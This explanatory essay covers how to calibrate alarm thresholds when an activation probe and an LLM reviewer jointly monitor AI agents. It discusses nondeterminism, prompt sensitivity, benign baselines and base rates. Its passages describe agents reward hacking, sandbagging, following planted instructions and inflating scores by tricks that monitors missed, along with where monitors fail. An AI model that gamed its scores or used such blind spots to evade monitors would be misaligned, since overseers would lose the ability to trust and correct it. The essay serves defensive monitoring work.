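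A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. The median rates across questions were only 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight questions. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to rank and varied which one came first, so the order may explain some of the changes.

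When a monitor flags few tasks, the share of all verdicts that change between readings understates how much its flags change. Suppose a second reading clears 10 of the reviewer's 40 flagged tasks and flags 10 others. This changes only 1% of the day's 2,000 verdicts but removes a quarter of the original flags.

Even with the temperature set to zero, a model can give different answers to the same request, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can therefore change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's calculations contain a huge number of such sums. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors change the order of additions with the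 size of the input. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on which other requests arrive with it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins.

These small differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token changes, the model continues from different text. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three small open models that always chose the most probable token, and changed only the batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token 25% of inputs had different tokens. In a 32-bit format none did. (Anyone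 who checks a model's outputs by recomputing them has to tolerate the same variation, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) discusses.)

Khatri also measured the effect on activation probes, changing the number format as well as the batch size. For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, which would be one or two tasks a day in the running example. For probes that read the twentieth generated token, 2.76% changed. Nearly all of those changes were on inputs for which the model had generated different text. On those inputs, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched.

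A probe is therefore highly repeatable if it reads the same text. In the study, the company should feed the recorded text back through the agent's model rather than generate new text. Its own probe may be less steady than Khatri's, which sorted film reviews and spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, and a score that is the highest of many steps has more chances to land near the cut-off. Accuracy is a poor check on repeatability because verdicts that change from right to wrong cancel out those that change from wrong to right, and it understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

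### Wording and context

Testing a reworded prompt also means running the monitor again, so the company has to subtract the changes that a plain rerun would have produced. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* did this with up to 500 records of agents' behaviour from two safety benchmarks. Each judge evaluated every record three times with an identical prompt at temperature zero, and again with policies reworded without changing their meaning.

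| Judge | Identical reruns that disagree | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini's extra changes were within the range of chance. Without subtracting the rerun rate, it would have looked like the judge most sensitive to wording. Rewording affected GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model in the group, no more than rerunning did. For three of the judges, the most disruptive rewrite only moved the exceptions to the front of the policy. It changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the rerun rate.

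Lowering the temperature can hide this sensitivity to prompt wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model compare pairs of answers under 48 equivalent prompts. Two identical calls disagreed 35% of the time at temperature 1 and less than 1% of the time at temperature zero. But the variation due to the prompt rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054 on their scale. To see why, suppose that a reviewer flags a borderline task 60% of the time under one prompt and 40% under another. At temperature zero, it would always flag the task under the first prompt and never under the second. A company that only reran its reviewer with the same prompt would get the same verdict every time and wouldn't see that the verdict depended on the wording.

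It is easy to overestimate the effect of prompts when there are few repeats, because two equivalent prompts will give different results by chance. Feng and colleagues used K prompts, two orders of presentation and R repeats of each combination. The expected overestimate in this design is (K − 1)/(2KR) times the rate at which identical calls disagree. When they subtracted it, two judges changed places in a ranking by sensitivity to prompts. Subtracting the run variance, as in the worked table above, also corrects for this overestimate.

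How the content is presented can also change a verdict. *Style Over Substance* (2026) changed only the packaging around chatbots' replies. Two annotators checked 100 of the safety verdicts that flipped and found that 90 were errors by the judge. For one kind of packaging, a prompt telling the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing cut the flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The company should try a similar instruction before it accepts a large wording term as unavoidable.

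Extra context can make a monitor noisier even when the information is correct. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave monitors the full log of an agent that was matching orders to delivery records. The agent could raise its visible score by cheating, but many of its runs were honest failures. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, falsely flagged 10 of 35 honest failures. When also given an accurate list of what each action had changed, it flagged 20. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged between one and three across all the prompts and evidence tested. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, adding irrelevant version numbers and committee notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

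Relevant context may also fail to help. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their evaluations when it conflicted with their existing idea of what is safe. If a team has permission to delete production data, saying so in the reviewer's prompt may not stop the reviewer from flagging the deletions. The company should therefore run the study with the context it gives reviewers in practice, and test any change to that context as it would a change of prompt.

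### Cases that divide people

Some of the disagreement that remains after every rerun and rewording is about tasks where careful people would also disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* examined 400 descriptions of code changes, which six people had rated from 0 to 4 for how well they captured the change. All six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases, and the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart in nearly half. People seem to agree more often about safety. In ASSEBench, one of the benchmarks in the policy study, only about 10% of cases are ambiguous, meaning that the human labels depend on whether the standard is strict or lenient.

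But ambiguity does not explain all the instability. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts in that study came from clear cases under rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. To tell ambiguous cases from monitor errors, the company can ask three people to label a sample of disagreements independently. If all three agree on a case, one of the monitors is wrong. If they split, a clearer policy might resolve the disagreement, but a better monitor won't.

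### What averaging removes

If the reviewer reads every task five times and the company averages the scores, the run variance in the worked example falls from 0.030 to 0.006. The total variance falls from 0.250 to 0.226, so the standard deviation of the gap falls by only 5%, from 0.50 to about 0.48. The task, the kind of work and the wording contribute as much variance as before, because they are the same in all five readings.

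Kishore got a similar result in the simulation. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four readings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. In a cross-check, the company can average the reviewer's scores over several prompts, but it can't average the probe with the reviewer, because that would leave no gap to monitor.

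Repeat readings are more useful for individual verdicts near the cut-off. Yagubyan found that it took 11 readings for the majority verdict to match that of 50 readings with 95% probability, and 15 on the least stable questions. Reading 2,000 tasks a day 11 times each would take 22,000 calls, so the company would have to restrict repeats to borderline tasks. It should include tasks just below the cut-off as well as just above it, because if it rereads only flagged tasks, it will clear some false alarms but never find a task the reviewer missed by chance.

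The company doesn't need to repeat runs to measure the daily disagreement rate, because run noise mostly cancels over 2,000 tasks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items ten times on each of several measures, and the 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. In Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, noise between identical calls was large on single items of a safety benchmark but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%, and differences between judges over particular items contributed another 16.7%. Adding more tasks does not reduce a shift that affects every task. The company should therefore allow for prompt edits, model updates and changes in the mix of work when setting the rate threshold,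 and for run noise as well when setting the case threshold.

### Choosing the benign cases

The result depends heavily on which benign tasks go into the study. Suppose that a normal day looks like this, again with invented figures.

| Benign work | Tasks | Disagreement rate | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy successes | 1,600 | 1% | 16 |
| Honest failures | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| Unusual but legitimate work | 100 | 13% | 13 |
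| Total | 2,000 | 2.35% | 47 |

If the company studied only easy successes, it would expect 20 disagreements a day, and the usual 47 a day would look like an emergency. It could make this mistake without noticing, for example by studying only tasks whose tests passed. Studying only tasks that neither monitor flagged would be even worse, because the disagreement rate would then be zero by definition.

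Published results support the general pattern. In the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, 94% of the replies were safe, and the variance was concentrated in the 6% of borderline cases. Noise between identical calls was about 33 times as high for questions about sex crimes as for questions about specialised advice. The evidence on honest failures is weaker. In Kezendirane's largest experiment, the small monitor flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes with one prompt, and 30% and 26% with another. But when given identical prompts and evidence, the small monitor flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures above and Gemini flagged one, so they disagreed on at least 19. The company should therefore estimate each group's rate separately, as it does for its main kinds of task.

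### Checking that the benign cases are benign

Ordinary traffic can contain a lot of misbehaviour, as Goodfire's reward-hacking figures showed. Kezendirane checked for manipulation without relying on a monitor's output. A program replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment, undid any suspected manipulation in the final result, and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the manipulation had inflated it. For a software task, the company could restore the original tests and see whether the agent's code still passes them.

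Such checks find only tricks that someone has thought of. Kezendirane also staged 25 runs in which the agent raised its score by adding unnecessary orders to the job, a trick that no rule or prompt mentioned. A rule-based check and Gemini both missed all 25. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but did not call it manipulation. The small monitor flagged all 25, though its explanations were wrong. Letting Gemini, the stronger monitor, settle the disagreements would have led the company to record 25 cases of real misbehaviour as benign noise.

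People should therefore read a random sample of the baseline, including tasks that both monitors passed. If they find no misbehaviour in 300 records, and would have recognised any that was there, the company can be 95% confident that misbehaviour affects less than about 1% of the baseline.

How much contamination changes the estimate depends on how often the monitors disagree about misbehaviour. With the earlier miss rate of 20% and correlation of 0.4, they disagree on 19.2% of misbehaving tasks, compared with 2.35% of benign ones. If 0.5% of the baseline tasks involve misbehaviour, measured disagreements rise from 47 a day to about 49. At 5% they rise to 64 and at 10% to 81, and the company would then treat these numbers as normal.

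The case threshold is much more vulnerable to misbehaviour in the baseline. Suppose the company sets it at the score gap that one baseline task in 1,000 exceeds. If 0.5% of tasks involve misbehaviour and the monitors disagree on 19.2% of those, about one baseline task in 1,000 is a disagreement caused by misbehaviour. If these tasks have the largest gaps, they account for almost all the tasks above the threshold, which is then too high to catch most tasks like them. Misbehaviour that both monitors miss lowers the baseline disagreement rate, because it adds tasks without adding disagreements.

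If the company deletes every disagreement that its staff cannot explain, it will remove difficult honest work along with the misbehaviour, and its thresholds will be too strict. It should delete only confirmed misbehaviour, label the unclear cases separately, and calculate the estimates with and without them.

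## Setting the alarm threshold for a single case

The case threshold determines which score gaps a person investigates. The company should set it in a fixed order. First it defines the alarm unit and a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. Then it collects independent benign units, calculates the threshold from them, freezes it and tests it on fresh data. If the company changes an earlier choice because of a later result, for instance by redefining a task after a bad test, the guarantees below no longer hold.

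### The alarm unit comes first

False alarms on single steps accumulate over a task. At a 5% false alarm rate per step, a benign task with five independent steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one, rising to 40% with ten steps and 64% with twenty. At 2,000 ten-step tasks a day, about 800 tasks would raise a false alarm, compared with 100 if the 5% rate applied to each task as a whole.

The remedy is to keep only each task's highest score across all its steps. A task crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. If 5% of benign tasks have a highest score above the threshold, the false-alarm rate per task is 5%, regardless of how many steps the tasks have or how strongly the steps depend on each other. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for agents whose runs vary in length. In the running example, the probe's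 score is already a maximum and the reviewer gives one score per task, so each task has one gap. If the reviewer scored every step, the company would calculate the gap at each step and keep the largest.

Calibrating on smaller units than the ones that matter has failed in practice. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that do predictive maintenance, exceeded its 5% limit on needless escalations when its thresholds came from separate windows of engine data. Calibrating over whole engine histories brought every version under the limit on both test sets. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared thresholds for robot monitors. On one robot policy, thresholds fitted separately to each moment of a run gave earlier alarms than thresholds that allowed for the whole run, but their balanced accuracy was 62% instead of 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the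 share of successful runs with no alarm.

The company also has to decide whether a retry belongs to the same unit. Gao grouped the same recorded attempts by an agent in different ways and recalibrated each time. With one attempt per unit, a monitor that didn't use activations caught 5 of 14 harmful units at its 5% setting. With up to ten attempts per unit, it caught 2 of 38. These samples are small, but the lower catch rate makes sense because more benign attempts per unit raise the highest benign score, and the threshold rises with it.

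### Dividing the false-alarm budget

Suppose the company's staff can read about 20 innocent tasks a day because of large score gaps. That is a budget of 1%. (How many of the alarms will be real depends on the base rate, which the next section takes up.)

Each monitor needs its own alarm in addition to the one on the score gap, because the gap is small when both monitors score a task as extremely suspicious. The extra alarms can raise the total false-alarm rate. If each of the three alarms has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the total is at least 1%, if the same benign tasks trigger all three, and at most 3%, if no benign task triggers more than one. These limits hold whether or not the alarms are independent.

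The total can come close to the upper limit. In one of the *ReAP* tests, two monitors, each with a nominal 15% false-alarm budget, watched 75 successful robot runs. One raised 14 false alarms and the other 13. Both flagged the same 6 runs, so 21 runs (28%) set off at least one monitor. Requiring both monitors to agree would have cut the false alarms to 6, but also the failures caught from 62 to 41 out of 75.

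The logarithmic scale affects how the company should divide its budget. No score is below zero, so the gap between the two scores can't be larger than the higher one. A score of 2 means that one benign task in 100 scores at least as high, so a task with a gap above 2 must be in the top 1% for one of the monitors. If staff already read everything in the top 1% for either monitor, an alarm for gaps above 2 won't show them any new tasks.

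The monitors' own alarms should therefore be stricter than the gap alarm. The company might allow a false alarm rate of 0.2% for each monitor and 1% for the gap, which would flag at most 28 innocent tasks a day. It could also merge the three into one alarm score, the largest of the gap, the probe's score minus 0.7 and the reviewer's score minus 0.7. The 0.7 is subtracted because a 0.2% event scores about 0.7 higher than a 1% event. The company would then need only one threshold and one budget. With three separate thresholds, each correct with 95% confidence, it can be only 85% confident that all three are correct.

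### Collecting independent benign units

The calculations below assume each benign unit is a separate random draw from the same kind of work the monitors will see later. Fifty runs of the same nightly job are closer to one unit than to fifty. Gao had this problem with an agent that operated business software through a browser. The test data alone contained 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent benign task templates, too few to set even a 10% threshold.

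A task used to build the score must not also be used to set the threshold. In another of Gao's datasets, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data, so Gao repeated the analysis without them. A cross-check has an extra source of overlap, because the company uses benign tasks to put both monitors on a common scale. It should use one set of tasks for this scaling and another to calculate the threshold.

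At 2,000 tasks a day, the company could collect 1,000 benign gaps in one morning, but they would reflect only that morning's work. A random sample from the past month would be better. Someone should read the records with the largest gaps, because those few tasks will determine the threshold. As before, the company should remove only confirmed misbehaviour from the sample.

### The order-statistic rule

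Suppose the company has the absolute gap between the two monitors' scores on each of 1,000 benign tasks, and a budget of 1%. Exactly 1% of all benign tasks have a gap above some true cut-off, c, which the company doesn't know. It stays within budget if its threshold is at or above c, so the risk is picking a threshold below c by chance.

The fifth-largest gap in the sample is below c only if four or fewer of the 1,000 gaps exceed c. Each gap exceeds c with probability 1%, so on average ten do, and the binomial distribution gives a 2.9% chance that four or fewer do. The sixth-largest gap is below c only if five or fewer gaps exceed c, which has a 6.6% chance. A company that wants 95% confidence that its threshold is not below c can accept a 2.9% risk but not 6.6%, so it uses the fifth-largest gap as the threshold. A task raises an alarm if its gap is strictly larger than the threshold.

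In general, with m benign units, a budget of α and an accepted risk of δ, the company takes the largest rank r for which

Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summing over j from 0 to r − 1

and sets the threshold at the r-th largest gap. The strictest choice is r = 1, the largest gap of all. It is too low only if none of the m gaps exceeds c, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. If even that probability is greater than δ, no gap in the sample is a safe threshold. The company therefore needs (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, and taking logarithms gives the minimum sample:

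m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Budget | False alarms a day at the budget | Minimum units for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 29 |
| 5% | 100 | 59 |
| 1% | 20 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2,995 |

The minimum of 299 units is a poor target. With a 1% false-alarm budget, the threshold is then the largest benign gap, and the false-alarm rate averages only one in 300. The company would be using a third of its budget and missing misbehaviour it could catch within that budget. With 1,000 units, the average is 0.5%. With 10,000 units, or five days of traffic, the threshold is the 84th-largest gap and the average is 0.84%.

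The rule comes from general work on classifiers. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, proposed it after showing that simply keeping the sample error rate below the limit fails to keep the true rate below it. The minimum applies only to the benign cases held back for setting the threshold, not to the data used to train the classifier (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2018). The threshold also depends on δ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, use 10% by default, which in this example would allow the sixth-largest gap.

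### Three other ways to choose the threshold

The table compares the rule with two alternatives that also use ranks, for 1,000 benign units and a 1% budget.

| Method | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile | 11th-largest gap | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 10th-largest gap | 1.0% | 46% |
| Order-statistic rule | 5th-largest gap | 0.5% | 2.9% |

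The plain percentile leaves exactly ten of the 1,000 gaps above the threshold. It assumes the sample is large enough to match the population, so it makes no allowance for sampling error. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) presents the order-statistic rule as a correction to this method.

A normal-theory limit sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. It works with very few cases, but it assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution even in the far tail, where the company has the least data. Score gaps on a logarithmic scale don't follow a normal distribution. If the two monitors' benign scores were independent, the gap would have a standard deviation of 0.61, and a share 10⁻ᵗ of benign tasks would have a gap larger than t. For a 1% budget, the normal limit would be 2.58 × 0.61, or 1.58, and 2.6% of benign tasks would exceed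 it. For a 0.1% budget, nearly 1% of benign tasks would exceed the limit, almost ten times the budget.

Conformal risk control guarantees the false-alarm rate on average over all the calibration samples that the company might have drawn. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give the condition:

(n / (n + 1)) × (observed false-alarm rate) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ budget

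With n = 1,000 and a 1% budget, up to nine gaps can exceed the threshold. The method needs only 99 calibration units for a 1% budget and 19 for 5%. It assumes that the calibration units and the future unit are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. This assumption is weaker than independence, and Gao notes that it is not enough on its own for the order-statistic guarantee.

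The conformal guarantee covers the average over possible calibration samples, so it is of limited use to a company that draws one sample and uses the threshold for months. In *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a conformal threshold with a 10% budget gave average false-alarm rates of 10.8% to 13.1% across six versions of the monitor on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the rates were 7.2% to 9.1%. All the versions for a benchmark shared the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split could have raised all six rates on τ²-Bench. These results are compatible with the guarantee, which allows the false-alarm rate on a single split to exceed the budget.

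The stricter guarantee reduces detection somewhat. In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, Schirmer and colleagues found that conformal risk control and a high-probability bound both met their guarantees. Conformal control caught more of the incorrect mathematical answers, as expected from its lower threshold. The company could reasonably choose conformal control if it recalibrates often and can handle some extra work. In the example, the true false-alarm rate would probably stay below about 1.6%, or 31 false alarms a day. The order-statistic rule is safer for a threshold that will stay in place for months.

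Even a more elaborate score needs calibration. Sadhuka and colleagues divide the probability of seeing a task's scores so far in a failed run by the probability of seeing them in a successful run. If this ratio were exactly right, a threshold of 1/α would keep false alarms below α without any calibration data. But developers have to estimate the ratio. When Schirmer and colleagues tested a version that relied on this result, it exceeded its limits at the 5% and 10% settings on one model's mathematical answers. A version with a calibrated threshold stayed within them.

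### Freezing the threshold and testing it

Before the test, the company should record the threshold, the versions of both monitors, the prompt and the definition of a task. Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a monitor look better than it is. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how often a monitor's first alarm came while an agent was doing harm, not before or after. For one type of attack, choosing the threshold on separate data instead of the test data lowered this rate by about 12 percentage points on average.

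The test needs fresh benign tasks to check the false-alarm rate and staged misbehaviour to measure the detection rate. A threshold at the fifth-largest of 1,000 calibration gaps should produce about five alarms on 1,000 fresh benign tasks. Twelve would be a warning sign, even though 1.2% is only slightly over the false-alarm budget. If nothing has changed since calibration, each of the 16 largest gaps in the two samples combined is equally likely to come from either sample. Twelve or more fresh alarms would mean that at most four of those 16 came from the calibration sample, which is as likely as getting at most four heads in 16 coin tosses, just under 4%.

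If the test fails, the company should find out why the fresh tasks differ before it calibrates again. It then needs another fresh sample, because the first one has influenced the threshold. It also has to recalibrate after a lasting change in the monitors or the work, as a later section explains.

### Four monitoring problems at fixed thresholds

Gao's October 2026 audit shows how often a promising probe can fail a procedure like this one. The audit covered four questions: whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out planted instructions, and whether a browser agent would fail its task. Gao set each threshold with the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence. The table gives results for probes alone. For planted instructions, one probe read the last token of the agent's request and the other averaged the activations over the whole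 request.

| Problem | Benign calibration units | AUROC | Detection / false alarms, 5% budget | Detection / false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.94 | 50% / 1.0% | 65% / 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 72% / 1.8% | 78% / 8.7% |
| Planted instructions, last token | 100 | 0.80 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| Planted instructions, average | 100 | 0.92 | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
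| Browser failures | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

The averaging probe is the one mentioned earlier that caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. Its AUROC measured how well it ranked single attempts over the whole range of scores. The alarm instead used the highest score in a case of up to ten attempts, and its threshold was the second-highest such score among 100 benign cases. Only scores at the extreme top of the range could trigger it, and no harmful case scored that high. At the 10% setting, the probe caught 4 of the 38. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 harmful cases and so labels the evidence insufficient. Zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, but even that rate would be useless to the company.

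The last-token probe failed differently, because the benign cases changed between calibration and test while the code and thresholds stayed the same. Its 10% threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, so about 5% of new benign cases should have exceeded it. In the test, 14 of 75 did (18.7%). A monitor without activations and a combined monitor each raised 15 false alarms (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms.

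The false-alarm rate can also be much higher for one kind of task than it is overall. At the 5% setting, the monitor without activations raised false alarms on 2.7% of benign cases overall but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. In the running example, the company could meet its 1% budget with 10 false alarms among 100 database migrations and 10 among the other 1,900 tasks, but the team that runs the migrations would face a 10% false-alarm rate. To guarantee a 1% rate for migrations alone, the company would need at least 299 benign migrations, or three days' worth.

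The audit still supports pairing probes with other kinds of monitor. Adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting, and of refusals from 61% to 72%. But none of the monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both budgets. The evidence on agents is also narrow, since both agent tests probed one layer of one small model, and the planted-instruction test used one kind of attack.

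Gao also trained a refusal probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A company choosing between the probes by AUROC would therefore have picked the one that performs worse at this setting. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%, so this kind of training is not a dependable fix either.

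### Tied scores and budgets that a monitor cannot reach

Suppose the reviewer scores tasks from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of benign tasks. An alarm set at 10 has a 3% false-alarm rate, and an alarm set above 10 never goes off, so no threshold gives a rate of 1%. The lowest false-alarm rate a working alarm can have is the share of benign tasks that get the highest possible score. Pramod and colleagues call this rate the saturation floor.

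The order-statistic rule remains valid when scores tie, provided that only a strictly larger score raises an alarm. But in this example the fifth-largest of 1,000 benign scores would almost certainly be a 10, so the reviewer's alarm would never go off. A false-alarm rate of zero in a test may therefore mean only that no alarm was possible. Huang and colleagues had this problem with two older methods for finding anomalies in computer logs. The usual scores took so few values that the conformal threshold allowed no alarms, so they switched to finer-grained scores.

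Some monitors have a very high minimum false-alarm rate. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on agents that had received planted instructions, and counted a run as benign if the agent refused them. Two monitors could not get below false-alarm rates of 63% and 86%. The first judged the intent of everything in the conversation, including the planted text, so it gave the highest score to many runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. When the researchers gave a monitor the same context but asked it to judge only the agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. These monitors already averaged five readings per score. Averaging creates intermediate scores, but it can't separate runs that get the maximum score of 10 on every reading.

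A finer score, like the one Jha used, can help when the ties come from rounding. The company should also check that the common scale is based on enough benign tasks. If it calculates shares from 1,000 tasks, it can't distinguish a one-in-1,000 score from a one-in-10,000 score, so a very strict budget needs a larger set.

Ties can also prevent a cross-check from catching disagreement in one direction. If 3% of benign tasks get the reviewer's top score, that score converts to −log₁₀(0.03), or 1.52, on the common scale. The gap can't exceed the higher score, so a task that the reviewer scores high and the probe scores low has a gap of at most 1.52. With a threshold of 2, such a task can never raise a gap alarm, though the opposite disagreement still can. Before freezing the threshold, the company should calculate the largest possible gap in each direction. If either is below the threshold, the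 company should set a separate threshold for each direction and divide the budget between them.

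## Allowing for rare misbehaviour and limited reviewers

The company can use its budget of 20 innocent alarms a day to estimate how much its reviewers will have to read, but not how often they will find misbehaviour. That depends mostly on how common misbehaviour is. If it is very rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, even with good monitors. The company then has to decide which alarms are worth reading, keep its reviewers attentive, and find out what misbehaviour both monitors miss.

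### From base rate to precision

Stefan Axelsson argued in 1999 that when intrusions into computer systems are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make many of a detector's alarms false. He imagined an installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Suppose a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000. It would raise about 10 false alarms a day, a third of its total. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 20 real ones.

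If π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then a share πD of all tasks are misbehaviour that raises an alarm, and a share (1 − π)F are benign tasks that raise one. Therefore

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The same relation is simpler in odds, the number of real alarms for each false one:

odds = π/(1 − π) × D/F

The last factor, D/F, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alarm is to go off on misbehaviour than on benign work.

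In the running example, the monitors disagree on 2.35% of benign tasks. Suppose that in staged tests they disagree on 40% of tasks with subtle misbehaviour. This would happen if each monitor caught half of the misbehaviour and their misses had a correlation of 0.2, since 30% of it would then be caught by both monitors, 40% by exactly one, and 30% by neither. The likelihood ratio of a disagreement is 40/2.35, or about 17.

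| Base rate | Misbehaving tasks a day | Real disagreements a day | Innocent disagreements a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 47 | 1 in 590 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.8 | 47 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 4 | 47 | 1 in 13 |
| 2% | 40 | 16 | 46 | 1 in 4 |

The number of disagreements hardly changes from row to row, so the company can't tell its base rate from its workload. At the lowest base rate, staff would read for nearly two weeks, on average, to find one real case.

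Because the detection rate can't exceed 100%, more than half the alarms can be real only if the false-alarm rate is below the odds of misbehaviour. When misbehaviour is rare, those odds are almost the same as the base rate. With a 40% detection rate and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 4 in 100,000. To certify a threshold that strict with 95% confidence, the company would need about 75,000 benign tasks, or more than five weeks of traffic.

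### How published detectors and human auditors would fare

Most published tests contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic probably does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal agents. In test sets that mixed good and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

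The researchers then trained their own detectors on synthetic records of agents' work. One detector combined the list of tools an agent had used with general features such as the length of the run. Its AUROC was 0.88, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks it flagged 19.2% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. A second detector had an AUROC of 0.94 and flagged 4.5% of harmless runs, so 23.8% of its alerts would be correct at the same base rate.

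The type of harmless work mattered about as much as the choice of detector. The first detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harder ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. A test of precision therefore needs to include difficult harmless work, just as the baseline does.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On recorded runs from a benchmark called AgentDojo, it separated attacks from benign runs about equally well with Llama 3.3 and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (AUROC 0.930 and 0.934). But the Llama version flagged 17.3% of benign runs and the Claude version 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be about 10% for Llama and 32% for Claude. On the synthetic records,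 the Claude version's precision would fall to 5.4%.

Results are better for some obvious kinds of misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had language models read agents' logs that people had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. But even if a model caught every case at that false-alarm rate, only 29% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of logs contained misbehaviour, and only 2% would be correct if 0.1% did.

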